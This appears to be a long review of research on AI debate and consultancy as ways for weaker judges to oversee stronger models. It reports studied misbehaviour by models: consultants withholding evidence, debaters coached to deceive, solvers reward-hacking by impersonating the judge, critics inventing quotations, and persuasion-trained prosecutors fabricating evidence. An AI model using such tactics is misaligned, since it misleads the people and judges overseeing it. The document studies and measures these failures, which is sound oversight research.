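The human results come from 953 judgements. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether or not they could ask questions, and asking questions didn't improve their accuracy. The lack of improvement is surprising, since judges can use questions to steer a debate towards the points they doubt most. Judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. When Khan and colleagues counted only judgements made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the debates without questions remained, and accuracy on those rose to 94%.

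### Why better consultants made judges less accurate

Khan and colleagues also applied best-of-*N* selection to consultants, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Unlike with debaters, choosing from more drafts helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the correct one, and the judge's accuracy fell.

They suggest this is a side effect of how companies train the models. Training with human feedback already makes a model good at defending correct answers but leaves it poor at defending false ones. Selection can therefore improve the wrong side more, by picking out deceptive approaches that the model seldom takes in a first draft.

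That may well be true, but accuracy could fall even if selection helped both sides equally. A very skilful consultant with no opponent pushes accuracy towards 50%, and the wrong side can gain more percentage points simply because it starts further from 100%. For example, an extra 100 Elo points raises a 60% win rate to 73%, but a 90% win rate only to 94%.

The training explanation also does not show why selecting among drafts helped the correct side more overall in debates. Debaters come from the same models and have the same weakness on the wrong side, so selection should have plenty of room to improve them too. GPT-4-Turbo's scores for drafts did vary more on the wrong side, which suggests that selection was discarding many poor arguments there. The obvious difference is that debaters face an opponent, which gets better at exposing weak arguments as its own drafts improve.

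In one consultancy, the question was why nobody in a small town knows a man called Haron Gorka. He is a visitor from another star system, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name. It quoted several townspeople who had never heard of him and left out a line about his people visiting every habitable star system. The human judge suspected that Gorka might be an alien and asked about this, but the consultant never produced the line, and the judge ended up slightly favouring the wrong answer. An opposing debater could have quoted the line.

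In 74% of the consultancies that people judged wrongly, the judge had been unable to get important evidence out of the consultant. Model judges did become more accurate in consultancies as the number of rounds increased to six, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer became less persuasive. Extra rounds did not make model judges more accurate in debates.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast when two model judges assessed claims about Covid and climate change. Consultants arguing for the correct answer made the judges more accurate, and those arguing for the wrong answer made them much less accurate. The judges' accuracy varied less after debates.

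### Debaters that gave up the wrong side

Training for honesty also caused a more basic problem. Debaters assigned a wrong answer often undermined their own case or admitted that the other answer was correct. Some did so even when explicitly instructed not to.

Concessions make a debate experiment look more successful than it is. Suppose the judge is right in 70% of debates without a concession, and the debater on the wrong side concedes one debate in ten. The judge gets all the conceded debates right, so overall accuracy rises to 73%. The apparent truth advantage rises from 147 to 173 points, although correct answers are no easier to defend against a debater that is trying to win. If a model always conceded the wrong side, accuracy would be 100%, but the method would fail where it was most needed, on questions where the model doesn't know which answer is wrong.

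Khan and colleagues dealt with this partly through their choice of questions. They had begun with other tests, including MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. On many of these it is very hard to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and debaters often conceded or pointed out errors in their own arguments. Changing the instructions didn't solve the problem. Questions about a long story give a debater much more material, and the best distractor usually has some real quotations in its favour, so the models were more willing to defend it.

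They also changed the instructions in several ways:

- The conversation with each debater included a ready-made reply, written as if by the model, in which it accepted its assigned answer and promised to argue for it. This helped Claude 2.1 in particular.
- Consultants had to begin their private notes by restating their position and why they shouldn't concede.
- When a debater revised a draft, the instructions repeated its assigned answer and allowed it to ignore any criticism that would weaken its case.
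- The model writing the criticisms had to help the debater defend its side, even if the story contained no supporting quotation.

The last two changes were necessary because critique and refinement made debaters concede more often. An honest critic would sometimes demand evidence that didn't exist, and the debater would then concede.

Rewording a small part of the consultants' instructions led to concessions on an extra 3% of the questions. Some improvements worked for Claude models but not for GPT models, so the team had to test each change on both.

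When Khan and colleagues gave the debater on the wrong side its own instructions, with tips on how to deceive the judge, accuracy rose, usually because the debaters had started admitting that their answers were wrong. Accuracy can therefore be misleading, since this rise doesn't show that debate works well against deliberate deception. Giving both debaters identical instructions avoids the problem. It also lets experimenters use the method on questions where nobody knows the answer, because they don't need to know which debater should receive the tips.

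For the same reason, the team chose its instructions by the debaters' overall Elo ratings rather than the judge's accuracy. A debater that concedes loses debates, so its rating falls even while the judge's accuracy rises. To earn a good rating, it must argue well on both sides. The rating can also be calculated without an answer key, which would matter if people used debate on questions beyond their own knowledge. Letting debaters write private notes before arguing raised ratings the most.

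These measures reduced concessions without ruling them out, so reluctance to defend a false answer may still explain part of the truth advantage in the tournament. It probably doesn't explain why the advantage grew with extra drafts. A draft that concedes would score poorly for persuasiveness, so debaters with more drafts to choose from should have conceded less, which on its own would have narrowed the gap between the two sides. Reluctance might still explain some of the differences between different companies' models.

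### The judge affects the ratings

Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo later judged the transcripts of all 40 matches, and some win rates changed a lot. The table shows the win rates of three GPT-3.5-Turbo debaters, averaged over both sides.

| Match | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (best of 8) against GPT-4-Turbo (best of 32) | 18.1% | 25.3% | 30.4% |
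| GPT-3.5-Turbo (one draft) against Claude 2.1 (critique and refinement) | 13.5% | 21.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (best of 16) against Claude 2.1 (one draft) | 42.3% | 49.7% | 52.7% |

In the match against GPT-4-Turbo, a change of judge cut the stronger debater's lead from 262 Elo points to 144. With Claude 2.1 as judge, the lead was 188 points.

Part of the difference may be that weaker judges guess more. A judge that copied GPT-4-Turbo's verdict in 61% of debates and chose at random in the rest would raise the weaker debater's win rate in that match from 18% to 30%, as it did under GPT-3.5-Turbo. The same mixture would give the single-draft debater a 28% win rate against Claude 2.1, close to the actual 29.5%.

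But guessing only pulls win rates towards 50%. It would give the debater with 16 drafts a win rate of 45%, well below the actual 52.7%. GPT-3.5-Turbo must have found different arguments persuasive, at least in this match. Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign across the whole tournament that judges ranked debaters from their own model more highly, as they might if they favoured their own style of writing.

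GPT-4-Turbo both chose the drafts and judged the debates, so best-of-*N* made the debaters better at persuading GPT-4-Turbo in particular. Versions of Claude 2.1 that used best-of-*N* tended to rank lower with the other two judges. When GPT-4-Base, an earlier-stage OpenAI model without the chat training, chose the drafts instead, GPT-4-Turbo was less accurate as a judge, and its accuracy rose less clearly with the debaters' skill. The main result, that more highly rated debaters led to higher accuracy, still held with all three judges, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate throughout.

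Judges can reward length as well as good argument. In a separate tournament, Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and the longer ones earned higher ratings. They therefore introduced strict word limits to keep debaters from gaining rating points just by writing more.

Human judges also seem to have their own preferences. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters on people, a Claude 2.1 and a GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose ratings averaged over the model judges were 79 and −60. People judged these debaters less accurately than the strongest debater in the human tests, which was rated 141, as expected from the tournament. But the two weaker debaters produced very similar results despite the 139-point gap between them. Their test used different questions from the main one, so the comparison isn't exact.

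In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) cite Khan and colleagues as evidence that models and people largely agree about what is persuasive. They note that model judges could therefore provide inexpensive feedback for training persuasive models. The results for the weaker debaters suggest that a model trained this way might improve its rating with model judges without improving as much at persuading people.

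### Did verified quotations decide the result?

Another objection is that verified quotations favored the correct answer, since a story usually contains more evidence for it. Khan and colleagues tested this by running debates and consultancies with both quotations and arguments, with only quotations, and with only arguments. GPT-4-Turbo judged all of them.

The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, when a debater could lie more easily about what happened in the story. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate because it gave the debater on the wrong side a chance to explain the evidence away. The objection is therefore largely correct, since a substantial part of the truth advantage came from the quotation system. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence because without it, they write,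 a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct.

The judge also has to give verified quotations more weight than unverified ones. With the first set of instructions, model judges trusted both equally. Khan and colleagues wrote stricter instructions and tested them on altered transcripts in which one side's verified quotations were marked unverified. Accuracy was now high when the wrong side's quotations were altered this way and low when the correct side's were. The judge was doing what it should, but its verdict depended so much on the marks that changing them could change the winner even when the wording of the arguments stayed the same.

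Verification doesn't guarantee that a quotation supports the answer, because the program checks only whether the words appear in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. In one debate, the question was what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. Paul and the narrator turn out to be aliens, but Paul is looking for a source of meat, while the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The debater on the wrong side quoted the narrator's explanation and attributed it to Paul. The quotation was real, so it received the verified mark, and the human judge gave that as a reason for leaning towards the wrong answer. The other debater could have used a longer quotation that showed who was speaking, but kept repeating a short one that didn't.

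The result is still informative despite the quotations, because people often settle arguments with evidence that others can check. Khan and colleagues suggest that debaters in other fields could similarly use simulations or experimental data. But the result may not carry over to questions that depend on difficult reasoning or on knowledge that is hard to cite.

The researchers' own early attempts give some reason for doubt. Before turning to QuALITY, they had two copies of GPT-4 debate ten sets of questions with no hidden text, and a third copy judged. On nine of the ten sets, the judge did worse than a single model answering without a debate. They also tried GPT-4 debaters with the weaker Claude 2 as judge, and the debates didn't help Claude 2 either. They suspected that Claude 2 wasn't good enough at weighing arguments and recommended trying again with better models.

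*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a test, with no hidden text, in which people again benefited substantially from debate. But when a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, was the judge, debate was no better than consultancy. The paper's proposed explanation is that a judge who can't see the story starts out close to guessing and has a lot to gain from a debate, whereas a model that already knows something about the subject has less to gain.

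## Training debaters to win from either side

Picking the best of many drafts can only find arguments that a model already writes occasionally. Training changes the model, so it can make rare habits of argument common, including dishonest ones. Training is also what Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. The growing truth advantage in the 2024 tournament would matter much less if it disappeared once models were trained to win.

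Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt to train debaters, using a version of Claude 2. The winning argument in each debate earned a reward equal to the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the losing argument lost the same amount. The debaters' ratings rose with training, but the judge's accuracy clearly improved, from 73.1% to 77.7%, only when Radhakrishnan trained the judge too. Because that gain came from a better judge, it is weak evidence about the debaters.

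### Learning from pairs of speeches

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) got more accurate verdicts while keeping the judge fixed. Their debater, Meta's small open model Llama 3 8B, first learned to imitate speeches by the human debaters of Michael and colleagues and the GPT-4-Turbo debaters of Khan and colleagues. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, because the ordinary version was overconfident and sided with a consultant 72% of the time.

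The debates had two rounds, and the judge couldn't see the story. The training method was a variant of direct preference optimization, which shows a model two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. Arnesen and colleagues produced the pairs like this:

1. Two copies of the model debate a question, one defending each answer. One copy is the target.
2. Each time the target speaks, it writes two speeches instead of one, and the debate continues separately from each. After two rounds there are four complete transcripts.
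3. The judge gives its confidence in the target's answer for each transcript. A second-round speech appears in one transcript and gets that score. A first-round speech appears in two and gets the average.
4. The model trains on the three resulting pairs of speeches.

The strength of each lesson depends on how far apart the scores are. If two speeches score *c*₁ and *c*₂, the model trains towards this probability of preferring the first:

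target preference = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(*c*₁ − *c*₂)))

Scores of 65% and 45% give a target of 80%, and equal scores give 50%. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer to the same question, so being right or wrong affects them equally, and the model learns to argue better for whichever side it has. Under Radhakrishnan's reward, by contrast, a well-made case for a wrong answer could score badly just because the answer was wrong. Arnesen and colleagues ran two rounds of training, each adding 7,512 pairs drawn from both sides of 1,252 questions, and never used the correct answers as a reward.

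### Better debaters helped the judge, better consultants didn't

To measure skill, Arnesen and colleagues saved copies of the model (checkpoints) at different points in training and had them all debate one another, swapping sides. Against an average checkpoint, the model that had only imitated speeches won 31% of the time and the fully trained model won 67%. The fully trained model won 82.5% of the debates between the two. When models debated copies of themselves on 433 new questions, the judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained model, a small gain but far more than chance would explain.

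They also trained consultants by the same method. The judge accepted a consultant's answer 36% of the time before this training and about half the time after it, but became no more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with two stronger forms of consultancy, which use a consultant for each answer. These are the judge's accuracies averaged over all the checkpoints:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
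|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Of the nine-point gap in judge accuracy between consultancy and debate, four points come from hearing a case for both answers and three more from comparing the cases directly. Neither requires the debaters to reply to each other. Judges were also just as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither debater can answer the other. This fits poorly with the 2018 proposal, which relies on honest debaters refuting lies. However, an 8-billion-parameter model may be bad at refutation, and stronger debaters might use the second round better.

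Having an opponent seems to matter more during training. In a one-round test, the judge sees two opening speeches, one for each answer, whether they come from a debate or from a pair of consultants side by side. Judge accuracy was the same for both at the start of training, but in the second half every debater checkpoint led to higher accuracy than every consultant checkpoint. The difference was statistically significant for all but the last consultant checkpoint.

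Training also changed how much the models quoted from the story. Debaters quoted 96% more words than they had at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this drop was barely significant, and 98% of the material quoted in their second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues also tried an ordinary GPT-4o as judge. Its win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with the training judge's for debaters, but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had probably learned some tricks that were specific to the training judge.

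### What happened on the right and wrong sides

Arnesen and colleagues don't report separate win rates for the right and wrong sides. For each question, they average the judge's confidence in a debater across two debates, one on each side, and the debater wins if the average is above 50%. A debater that gets 75% when right and 35% when wrong averages 55%, so it wins the pair despite losing one of the debates. A model with a small but steady lead could win every pair but only half of its individual debates. The win rates therefore can't be used to rate the two sides separately, and they aren't directly comparable with those of Khan and colleagues.

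Self-play accuracy still gives the truth advantage, with 77% accuracy corresponding to 210 Elo points. If training raised accuracy from 75% to 79%, for example, the truth advantage would grow from about 191 points to 230, so the right-side rating would have risen about 40 points more than the wrong-side rating.

The wrong-side rating probably rose as well. With a 40-point increase in truth advantage, it would have fallen only if overall skill had grown by less than 20 points, equivalent to winning fewer than 53% of single debates against the starting model. The trained model won 82.5% of swapped pairs, so it probably did better than that. Training therefore most likely made the model better at defending both true and false answers, with a larger gain for true ones.

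For the consultants, the published averages are enough to estimate both sides. Half of the consultants defend the correct answer, so:

- right-side win rate = overall win rate + judge accuracy − 50%
- wrong-side win rate = overall win rate − judge accuracy + 50%

If accuracy stayed at its average of 68%, the results were roughly these:

| | Right-side win rate | Wrong-side win rate |
|---|---|---|
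| Before consultancy training | 54% | 18% |
| After consultancy training | 68% | 32% |

Consultants arguing for a false answer became nearly twice as successful, but accuracy didn't change because consultants arguing for a true answer gained as many percentage points. In Elo points, the consultants with a false answer gained slightly more, about 130 compared with 100. Accuracy can therefore stay flat while a model becomes much better at misleading.

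Reedi and colleagues found a similar link between skill and accuracy by improving the debaters' instructions instead of the models. They began with 35 written strategies in seven styles, such as appeals to reason, authority or emotion. In each of 20 generations, they dropped the lower-rated half of the strategies in each style and had a model write variations on the rest. In some runs they rated strategies by debates won, and in others by how well a pair of strategies led the judge to the correct answer. Selecting for wins did as well or better on new questions, and the drop in accuracy from training questions to new ones was up to 13.94% smaller.

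In a run with ten questions, the correlation between ratings and accuracy was 0.89. But Reedi and colleagues deliberately kept one of the seven styles inept as a control group, which may account for some of the correlation. In another run, deceptive strategies overtook appeals to reason in the last two generations. This single run suggests that the best way to win can change as the pressure continues.

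### Training a solver against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports a larger experiment with no assigned answers. It studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model acting as judge supplies the rewards. Such training is prone to reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

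One model, comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both solver and critic. The solver answered a competition-style mathematics problem and explained its solution, and the critic wrote a short critique of it. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes accepted the answer, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The solver therefore defended its own answer, right or wrong, while the critic gained by attacking every answer.

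In a shorter account also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie. They intend to give users only the solver's first response, so the critic's honesty matters only if it affects what the solver learns.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
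| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key, with no judge | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with an answer key, a gain of two points. It also kept accuracy near its peak, whereas without a critic accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. This second result is more certain than the two-point gain, which comes from three runs without a critic, four with one and a single run with the answer key. It also matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

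Kenton and colleagues tracked hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge's verdicts are all correct and about 0 if they are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 68 of these and 10 of the 25 wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.53. If the solver becomes more convincing and the judge accepts 74 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.34, even though the solver's reward rises from 0.78 to 0.94. In the real experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. The solver trained alone had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training.

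The coefficient compares how the judge treats right and wrong solutions to different problems, and the problems a solver gets wrong are probably also harder to judge. It doesn't measure truth advantage in the side-swap sense, because no model defended both a right and a wrong answer to the same problem.

The roles also give the critic lopsided practice, because once the solver is right three-quarters of the time, the critic argues the wrong side equally often. Early in training the critic often conceded, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew long, it won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The successful runs kept critiques between 50 and 150 words, which may also have cut some useful explanations.

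When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic began making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge, although the solver used capital letters and made accusations.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) had less success controlling the critic in *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift alongside Judge Hacking*. The solver improved, but the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, sometimes after first agreeing with it, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. Their results come from a single random seed and from easier problems, which Kenton and colleagues think the starting model could already mostly solve. Wells and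 colleagues didn't assign answers because a model can't learn to propose better ones if the experimenter supplies them.

It is also unclear how much training the critic helps. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self Play Best of N Optimization* found that adding a critic helped but optimizing it added little. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, untrained critics gave no benefit.

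### Training a persuader with no opponent

In an October 2026 experiment, Wei, Desai and colleagues rewarded a model almost entirely for changing a listener's mind. Their paper, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen3 model acted as the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence for each case, and had three turns to persuade a larger Qwen model acting as the juror. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

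Training worked very well by that measure. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised a stubborn juror's probability, which started at 10%, by an average of 49 percentage points. After training, the average increase was 86 points, to about 96%. A juror that certain on average can't be distinguishing much between strong and weak cases.

The prosecutor also invented more evidence, going from about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six. With the stubborn juror, nearly every trial contained at least one fabricated claim by the end of training, compared with 73% of trials with a neutral juror. The prosecutor also misrepresented real evidence more often and pressed the juror to change its belief. Fabrication increased in two settings that weren't part of the training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

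Fabrication was associated with larger changes in belief, but so were some honest methods, such as logical argument. The reward didn't distinguish between them. Not every fabrication was a deliberate lie. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, later checkpoints accepted more of them than earlier ones did. Training the models to spot fabrications made them almost perfect at it, yet they used about as many dishonest or coercive methods as before. Deducting reward for each use of such a method cut the number of uses by more than half, but the models also gained much less in persuasiveness.

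We can't tell from these results whether the truth advantage grew or shrank. The prosecutor always argued for conviction, and without a side swap we can't separate its skill from the strength of the evidence. The reward also didn't take into account whether the defendant was guilty. Without that information, even a swap would let us measure only skill and how much easier one verdict was to defend, not how much the truth helped.

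The missing opponent may partly explain the fabrications, since a defence lawyer could have pointed out that a claim wasn't in the evidence. But an opponent doesn't always prevent fabrication. The DeepMind critic invented quotations even when the solver could reply. The debaters trained by Arnesen and colleagues had both an opponent and a program that marked false quotations for the judge, and either could have encouraged them to use real evidence. To tell which matters, an experimenter could train some prosecutors alone and others against a defence lawyer, with and without checks on the evidence, then test them all on both sides of the same trials.

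## What changes when the debater chooses its answer

In ordinary use, nobody tells a language model which answer to defend. It gives an answer of its own and then argues for it. Results from assigned debates may therefore not carry over, because a model that picks its own answer argues for different things on different questions. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked at both situations using a single collection of transcripts. They sorted the transcripts by the answer each debater had to defend, and then again by the answer the model would have given if asked directly. (Kenton also led the 2026 training experiment with a solver and a critic, which is a separate study.)

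### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

The experiment used 128 questions from each of nine existing question sets, with two possible answers per question. For multiple-choice questions, the wrong answer was usually a random wrong option. That makes the wrong side harder to defend than in the 2024 tournament, where Khan and colleagues used the most tempting wrong answer.

| Type of task | Question sets | Hidden from the judge |
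|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY stories; BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; GPQA, very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation | The story, article or explanation |
| No hidden text | GPQA without the explanation; MMLU exam questions; TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions; PrOntoQA logic problems; GSM8K school mathematics | Nothing |
| Images | MMMU, college-level questions with pictures | Nothing |

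The main debater and consultant was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In each of a debate's three rounds, the debaters used the most persuasive of four drafts. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's small open model Gemma 7B.

When answers were assigned, judges were generally more accurate after debate than after consultancy. But when there was a hidden text, every judge was most accurate when it read the text itself. On text-only tasks with nothing hidden, debate made only GPT-3.5 more accurate than it was when answering alone. Debate made no reliable difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and it made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, which had no knowledge that it lacked.

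### Where the truth helped most

Kenton and colleagues rated debaters on each side in a separate tournament of one-round debates, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge. The five debaters were the three weaker models and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one using its first draft and one using the best of four drafts.

Being right helped all five debaters, particularly on the tasks with no hidden text. The larger advantage on those tasks may be due more to the judge than to the debaters. If a judge can answer 75% of the questions correctly before reading anything, two debaters who wrote nothing would still show a truth advantage of 191 Elo points on the 400-point scale. When the judge can't see the text, it depends much more on what the debaters tell it. The debaters' overall ratings were also further apart on the hidden-text tasks, and judges were more accurate with the higher-rated debaters.

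Kenton and colleagues found that the truth advantage grew with skill only on the hidden-text tasks, but a weak trend on the other tasks would have been easy to miss. The tournament sampled 512 pairings, roughly 60 per task, divided among ten pairs of debaters. The judges may also have been biased. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because their ratings favored writing from their own family of models.

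### How the open roles work

The idea of letting a persuader choose its answer comes from *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024). Roger argues that this can work even with a model that might be scheming against its users, provided that training pushes the model to produce the most convincing answers and justifications it can. Such training favours true answers only if they are easier to make convincing than false ones, so the proposal depends on the truth advantage.

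Kenton and colleagues created their open roles without running any new consultancies or debates:

1. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, letting it read the hidden text if there was one. Its reply counted as its chosen answer.
2. Each question already had two consultancies, one for each answer. They kept the one in which the consultant had defended the chosen answer, and called this open consultancy.
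3. They kept all the debates. In each one, they labelled the debater defending the chosen answer the protagonist. Its opponent, another copy of the model, defended the other answer. This was open debate.

The chosen answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text-only questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images.

Under this method, the consultant never chose its answer; the experimenters had just happened to assign it the one it would have given. They had still told it that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty," and had told the judge that the consultant might be defending either answer. If the judge had been told that the consultant was defending its own answer and was right 88% of the time, it would have had good reason to trust the consultant more.

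Judges are almost exactly as accurate overall in open debate as in assigned debate, because the transcripts are the same. The new information comes from comparing debates where the protagonist was right with those where it was wrong.

### How often judges followed right and wrong choices

In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to accept the consultant's choice whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they accepted right choices a little less often than in open consultancy, and wrong choices much less often. The table uses made-up acceptance rates with this pattern to show how it affects accuracy.

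| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a right choice | 90% | 80% |
| Judge accepts a wrong choice | 90% | 50% |
| Judge accuracy if the model is right on 88% of questions | 80% | 76% |
| Judge accuracy if the model is right on 71% of questions | 67% | 71% |

With these rates, open debate gives more accurate verdicts than open consultancy only if the model is wrong on more than a fifth of the questions. When a model is usually right, an opponent mostly creates doubt about correct answers. The actual results roughly matched this. Open consultancy led to higher accuracy on the hidden-text tasks, where the model was right most often. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both methods, but weaker judges still did better with open consultancy.

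If the judge's verdicts are used as rewards in training, it matters whether a model wins more often when it is right, as well as how accurate the verdicts are. In the table, a consultant gets as much reward for a wrong choice as for a right one, so training doesn't push it to correct its mistakes. A protagonist in a debate wins 30 percentage points more often when it is right. This is the main argument for open debate, even where open consultancy produces more accurate verdicts.

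Kenton and colleagues revised these results soon after publication, and the main change was higher judge accuracy in open consultancy. Roger had pointed out that weak judges would have scored better by simply trusting the consultant. The team then found that it had mistakenly selected consultancies using the judge model's direct answers instead of the consultant's. After the correction, weak judges were about as accurate in open consultancy as Gemini 1.5 Pro answering directly.

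The corrected figures imply that the judges accepted nearly all of the consultant's answers. If the consultant is right on 84% of questions and the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the judge must accept at least 93% of the answers to get within five points of the consultant's accuracy. Such a judge adds very little to the consultant's own answer.

Roger wasn't surprised that judges failed to catch the consultant's mistakes, and described open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, not to correct it when it is sincerely wrong. Open consultancy could still be useful if the model knows much more than its judge and the main worry is that the model will lie.

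### The questions that assignment mixes together

Suppose a model would answer 90 out of 100 two-option questions correctly. If an experimenter assigns it the wrong answer on 50 of them at random, it would have answered about 45 of those correctly, so on those it has to argue against its own view. If the model chooses freely, it argues for a wrong answer on only 10 questions, and on all 10 it defends the answer it would have given anyway.

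| | Assigned: correct answer | Assigned: wrong answer | Chosen: correct answer | Chosen: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for its own answer | 45 | 5 | 90 | 10 |
| Argues against its own answer | 5 | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong-side win rate for assigned answers comes mostly from debates on questions the model would answer correctly on its own, while the rate for chosen answers comes entirely from questions it gets wrong. The two rates can be very different even if the model is equally persuasive in both situations. Suppose the model gets 10% of questions wrong, and a judge accepts the wrong answer 70% of the time on those questions and 30% of the time on the rest. The wrong-side win rate is then 34% with assigned answers and 70% with chosen ones.

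Despite the higher rate, the judge accepts fewer wrong answers when the model chooses its answer. It accepts seven over the 100 questions, compared with about 17 when answers are assigned. A model that chooses argues for a wrong answer less often, but it persuades the judge in a larger share of those debates.

Assigning the answer can produce strange arguments, as in one of the consultancies that Kenton and colleagues published. The judge had to decide how many years ago an AI program first beat a professional at Go. Gemini 1.5 Pro had to argue for 1996, but it began by mentioning the well-known 2016 victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo. When the judge asked which program had won in 1996 and against whom, the consultant said that the records might be hard to find, then named a program from the 1990s but no opponent. The judge saw that it was avoiding the question and chose 2016. A model that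 answered 2016 when asked directly would never have chosen to argue for 1996, yet failures like this one lower its wrong-side win rate.

Across all the tasks, judges were less accurate in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy when the consultant was wrong, and about as accurate when it was right. Kenton and colleagues suspect the reason is that the questions a consultant gets wrong when it chooses its answer are harder than average, whereas wrong answers are assigned regardless of difficulty.

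This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The open consultancies are a subset of the assigned ones, with the same instructions, so the act of choosing can't have caused the difference. But the model's belief might have, because in every open consultancy it argued for an answer it would have given itself, and it may argue better for answers it accepts. To separate belief from difficulty, a second model that knows the correct answer could argue for the same wrong answers on the same questions. If it persuaded the judge just as well, difficulty would be the better explanation.

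The same problem affects open debate. Judges were less accurate when the protagonist chose the wrong answer than when it chose the right one, but the questions it got wrong may be harder for everyone. If so, judges would have been less accurate on them whoever was debating.

### When the critic can agree

In the open debates, one copy of the model always had to oppose the other, even when both would have given the same answer. Kenton and colleagues suggested a fully open version in which both debaters could pick the same answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) came close to this in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, using much newer models. A proposer wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended it. A critic, usually as capable as the proposer, then decided whether to agree or disagree and gave its reasons. A weaker judge labeled the solution correct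 or incorrect. In the open consultancy used for comparison, the judge heard only from the proposer.

The results are in macro-F1, which is more suitable than accuracy when correct and incorrect solutions aren't equally common. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Incorrect solutions get a similar score based on rejections, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of 44%, because it never catches an error.

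| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

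The last column covers only verdicts that turned out to be correct. Where debate failed, judges often stopped checking the solution once a critic had given an opinion, and summarized what the critic wrote instead of testing it. Debate also needed a critic that was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and in the two failed pairings the critic was little or no better.

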